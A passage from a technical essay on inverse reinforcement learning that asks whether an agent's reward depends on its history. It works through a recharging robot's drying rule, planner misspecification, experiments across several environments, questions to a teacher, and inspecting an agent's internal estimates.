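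The difference may also not depend on the agent. For any memoryless policy, the indifferent planner with a reward of zero has a shorter description than the same planner with a reward for repeating the previous move. Between these two decompositions, a simplicity prior favors the Markovian reward by roughly the same number of bits for every such agent, including one whose actual reward depends on history.

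### Ruling out the degenerate planners

The observer could also give degenerate planners no prior probability, on the grounds that a planner should respond to its reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) attributes the strange solutions in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof partly to planners that can behave in completely different ways in different environments. Assuming that a person uses the same planner for every task rules out some of these solutions. But the impossibility result still applies under this assumption alone, and the observer could infer a reward that encourages the worst possible behavior.

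Excluding the indifferent planner weakens the extension, because the zero-reward explanation and one of the history-dependent explanations rely on that planner. But it doesn't restore a clear choice between Markovian and history-dependent rewards. The habit of switching once after a bad experience can still be part of a planner that responds to rewards and works the same way in every task. To rule this out, the observer would have to exclude planners with memory as well as degenerate ones.

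Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because the observer can still mix the indifferent and greedy decompositions. Suppose the robot's policy needs memory on half of the tiles. The reward is Markovian if the planner encodes the policy on those tiles and the reward encodes it on the others, and history-dependent if the two sets of tiles are switched.

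### Rewards that depend only on states

Many researchers use rewards that depend only on the state. The copying reward depends on the action, so this restriction removes it from the Markovian class. If the robot never slips, a version of the copying reward can remain in the history-dependent class, because the robot's last two tiles determine its last move.

The extension doesn't need the copying reward, though. The observer can pair the indifferent planner with a zero reward in the Markovian class and, in the history-dependent class, with a reward for returning to the tile the robot was on two steps earlier. Both rewards depend only on tiles, and the difference between the classes is again at most a constant.

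The restriction matters if the observer also assumes a planner that seeks reward in the usual way. It then rules out the penalty for doubling back that the Markovian explanation of the detour relies on, so the observer would have to conclude that the reward depends on history, regardless of the length of its description.

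## Added assumptions that could settle the choice

If the planner can hold any memory that the reward lacks, simplicity is a poor guide to whether the memory belongs in the planner or the reward. To get a definite answer, an observer has to restrict the planner, restrict the reward, or find evidence that ordinary recordings don't contain.

### A planner without memory

The weakest useful assumption is that Markovian rewards always lead to memoryless policies. The same-state test then works even if the observer doesn't know which memoryless planner the robot has.

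Many biased planners meet this condition. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates people whose biases come from changes to the equation for the value of a state. Some plan only a few steps ahead, some overestimate their control over random events, and some are too optimistic. If they break ties by a rule that ignores the past, each of them always acts the same way in a given state.

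People sometimes judge an experience by its best moment instead of its total, and this bias is harder to classify than the others. The simulated version depends only on the rewards still to come. But someone who cared about the best moment of the whole trip would have to remember the highest reward so far, because after a reward of 5, a reward of 3 would add nothing. An observer could assign that memory to the planner or to the reward.

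The restriction also excludes habits and commitments to earlier plans, both common in people. It is therefore easier to defend for a robot whose planning code the observer knows than for a person.

### Errors about the planner

Inferring the reward itself requires a much more accurate planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0, where it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, to 1, where the two rankings can be exact opposites. They prove that if a planner responds continuously to the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can produce an error close to 1.

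For example, a Boltzmann robot that chooses the dryer over the charger 51 percent of the time slightly prefers the dryer, and one that does so 49 percent of the time slightly prefers the charger, so an error of two percentage points is enough to reverse the inferred preference. If the robot chose the dryer 90 percent of the time, the same error would hardly matter. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible reward, but the inference can still be accurate for an agent with clear preferences.

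A small error in the discount factor can matter because of potential shaping. If the true discount factor is 0.90, adding 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward has no effect on behavior. At 0.91, the same addition leaves an uncanceled −0.01Φ(s′). If a tile has a potential of 1,000, entering it then incurs a penalty of 10. Errors in α matter much less for the Boltzmann planner. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong α still gives a reward that ranks all policies correctly, and that no other kind of error guarantees this.

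Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too construct a case in which a tiny error in the planner causes a large error in the inferred reward, but the planner must be wrong at exactly the recorded actions. They then assume the planner is *strongly log-concave* in the reward's parameters. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never reverses the preference. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most a constant times the average divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities. In their experiments with simulated biases and recordings of people playing a lunar landing game, small errors in the planner led to small errors in the reward.

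Skalse and Abate object that this result assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have, and that log-concavity is hard to interpret. The first objection is stronger because potential shaping makes many rewards fit equally well and is also why errors in the discount factor are so harmful.

Errors in the discount factor, transition function or α don't affect the same-state test, because they only change which memoryless policy a Markovian reward produces. They do matter for the detour, where the robot never acts differently on the same tile and the observer has to compare how well particular rewards fit.

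### Biases that mislead and biases that help

Assuming the wrong planner harms the observer's inference more for some biases than for others. Chan and colleagues tested this in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. Assuming a Boltzmann planner for a person with a different bias sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to include in their plan. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann planner wrongly concludes that the two rewards are almost equally large.

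A known bias can also make behavior more informative. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so the observer learned practically nothing. When drivers planned three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and the observer gained about half the information needed to identify the reward.

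Biases can also look like memory. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* models a dieter with an impulsive system that likes donuts and a deliberate system that prefers kale. Overruling the impulsive system carries a penalty of ψ for each unit of reward that system gives up. With the paper's example rewards, the dieter chooses kale to eat now only if ψ is at most 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, the limit rises to 3.3 at the discount factors used in the paper's experiment, because the impulsive system discounts the future more. At ψ = 3, the dieter orders kale for tomorrow but takes a donut today. Both systems have fixed rewards and neither needs memory, though the reversal could be mistaken for a reward that depends on earlier choices.

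An observer could avoid modelling the planner in detail by assuming only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It keeps every reward consistent with all the limits, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. If the demonstrators vary enough, the method can recover rewards for an optimal policy that none of them demonstrated.

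This assumption is too weak to detect memory because a constant reward is Markovian and no demonstration can rule it out. Kim and colleagues use additional criteria to avoid selecting such rewards. Their method also summarizes each demonstrator by how often it takes each action in each state, which discards the order of events.

### Several environments

With a known planner, a second environment can reveal parts of a reward that have no effect in the first. Suppose a robot's reward depends on the state and action, and includes a bonus for moving north from a certain tile. If north leads to a tile with a matching penalty for leaving, the bonus and penalty may cancel as potential shaping. In a second building where north leads somewhere else, the penalty no longer cancels the bonus, so the bonus changes the robot's behavior.

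Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing which environments to collect demonstrations in. The observer first collects demonstrations in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behavior would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The loss from using the inferred reward in any of the environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

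The guarantee assumes a maximum-entropy expert with a known λ and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If the expert doesn't quite fit this model, there is an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. The observer may not need to identify the reward fully, however. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that sufficiently independent transition functions can guarantee that a reward works in new environments even if the observer can't determine it completely.

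The observer can test for memory with two buildings that are identical near the charger but have different entrances. The robot arrives through water in one and over a bridge in the other. The second building lets the observer see a dry robot near the brown tile, which the recordings of the detour don't show. A robot that values the brown tile should still visit it, while a robot with the drying rule should drive straight to the charger.

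This comparison doesn't help if any planner is allowed, because a planner that has the drying rule built in and ignores its reward makes the same predictions as the history-dependent reward in every building.

### Fixed features and a price for memory

Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards can reduce sensitivity to errors in the planner, but this works only if the true reward remains among them. The Markovian explanation of the detour needs a feature for doubling back, so the result depends on whether the observer's list of features includes one.

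The observer can also allow features that record the past and penalize each one. The type of memory matters as much as the amount. Memarian and colleagues tested a task in which an aerial vehicle had to visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, in that order. In ten new environments, a learner without memory succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. A learner with four memory bits, each recording whether the vehicle had visited a certain region, succeeded 11 percent of the time. Those bits don't record the order of the visits or the second visit to region 0. The learner with an inferred automaton succeeded in 96 percent of attempts.

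That automaton has seven states, which fit in three bits, so a penalty on the amount of memory would favor it over the four separate bits. On an easier task, though, the success rate was 93 percent with the four bits and 95 percent with the automaton, so success rates alone would give the observer little reason to prefer either kind of memory.

### Asking about the task

Memarian and colleagues inferred their automaton with L\*, an algorithm that learns from two kinds of questions. The first is whether a given sequence of subgoals completes the task. A demonstrator tries the sequence, and the environment returns success or failure.

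Once the answers determine an automaton, the learner checks it by inferring a reward with it and testing the resulting policy. If the policy fails too often, the learner looks for a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly and starts another round. In the task with five visits, one early automaton allowed the vehicle to go from region 0 to region 2 and then start over, which should have counted as failure. None of the three tasks needed more than three rounds.

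Asking which trips are acceptable can identify the drying rule without proving that the reward needs memory, because a Markovian reward can also rank every acceptable trip above the failed trip.

The observer should therefore also ask the teacher whether a robot that took the bridge does better by visiting the drying tile, assuming the trip is equally long either way. If the teacher says it doesn't, no Markovian reward fits the answers.

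Questions are most useful where demonstrations leave gaps, as the recordings of the detour do. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies robots whose demonstrations give uneven evidence about a reward's features, and corrects the inferred reward with targeted explanations from people. It assumes the robot already has a list of candidate features and that the demonstrator is a Boltzmann planner.

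All of these methods need a teacher who knows the task, since the robot's own answers would just be more behavior to interpret.

Sometimes the observer can act well without knowing which reward is correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the remaining rewards. Suppose a dry robot can charge on its fifth move, or on its seventh if it visits the brown tile on its third. Charging is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the drying rule is correct, the visit is unnecessary and lowers the discounted return by about 0.12. If the brown tile is itself worth 0.5, skipping it lowers the return by about 0.28. Visiting the tile has the smaller worst-case loss, so the observer should send the robot there.

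### Agents that are still learning

An agent's behavior can change with experience while its reward stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they prefer thrillers. An observer who compared the person's early and late choices might conclude that the reward depends on what the person has already watched.

The observer can test for this if learning eventually stops mattering. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models, the agent is a Boltzmann planner with imperfect Q-value estimates. The total error over the first n visits to a state is bounded by a function that grows more slowly than n, so the average error approaches zero.

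Suppose the total error over n visits is at most √n, α = 5, and a robot visits the junction 10,000 times, half of them while wet. The total error is then at most 100, so the average error over the 5,000 wet visits is at most 0.02. An error of this size changes the average probability of choosing the dryer by at most 0.05. The same holds for the dry visits, so apart from chance, learning can explain a difference of at most 0.1 between wet and dry robots. If wet robots choose the dryer 90 percent of the time and dry robots 10 percent, learning about a Markovian reward can't explain the difference. With only 20 visits, as in the original example, the limit is too loose to rule out learning.

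This test assumes that the robot remembers what it has learned and that its surroundings stay the same. If someone moves the charger every week, the robot's choices may never stop changing.

### Evidence from inside the agent

An observer can tell from behavior that an agent uses its past, but may need to examine the agent's internal states to find out how. For example, the three explanations of the dispatcher who avoids a shipping lane for one period after a late delivery predict the same behavior but different internal estimates just after the delivery.

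| Explanation | Estimated chance of another delay | Estimated value of the lane |
|---|---|---|
| History-dependent reward | 10% | 4 |
| Belief in lasting congestion | 60% | 4 |
| Habit of switching once | 10% | 9 |

If the dispatcher is artificial, an observer could change its stored record of the last delivery and check whether this changes its estimates of the chance of delay and the value of the original route. If neither estimate changes but the dispatcher still switches to the detour, the record affects the choice directly, as a habit would. If the estimated value falls while the estimated chance of delay stays the same, the record probably affects the reward.

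Finding the record doesn't show that the robot uses it to decide where to charge, since the robot might store whether it is wet only because wet wheels slip. Changing the record would show whether it affects that decision. The observer also has to identify the estimates correctly, which is easier in a program with separate components than in a neural network that combines them. If the observer can find only the estimated value, the observer can't tell the first two explanations apart.

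### A test before the robot gets wet

The observer can tell a drying rule in the recharging robot's reward from a drying habit in its planner by testing the robot before it touches water, when any record of getting wet is still empty.

The robot starts dry and chooses between two one-way corridors of equal length, one through water and one over a bridge. The corridors meet at a tile, and from there a single path leads to the charger, which the robot reaches on its sixth move. In the first version of the test, this path crosses a drying tile. In the second, a plain tile replaces the drying tile, and there are no drying tiles elsewhere. The robot can see the whole layout before it chooses.

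Under the drying rule, the corridors are equally good in the first version, since the robot dries off on the way. In the second version, a robot that goes through water can't earn the reward for charging. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 5, a Boltzmann robot takes the bridge 50 percent of the time in the first version and 95 percent in the second.

If the robot has a Markovian reward for charging and a habit of drying off when wet, it should take the bridge half the time in both versions. A Markovian dislike of water could make it favor the bridge, but by the same amount in both versions. In each version, the rest of the trip is worth the same from either corridor, so replacing the drying tile can't affect the choice.

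Suppose the observer runs each version ten times, and the robot takes the bridge five times in the first and ten times in the second. These choices are about 45 times as probable under the drying rule as under the best-fitting Markovian reward.

The robot might also avoid the water because it believes the charger doesn't work when wet. The observer can first let it charge while wet, often enough for the robot to learn that its battery fills normally.

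The test still needs the assumption that the robot doesn't plan around its own habits. Suppose its reward is Markovian, but it has a habit of never charging while wet. If it ignores this habit when choosing a corridor, it will take either one. If it foresees that the habit will stop it from charging, it will take the bridge in the second version, just as it would under the drying rule. A robot that plans perfectly around this habit behaves like one with the drying rule in every building, so changing the layout won't separate these two explanations.
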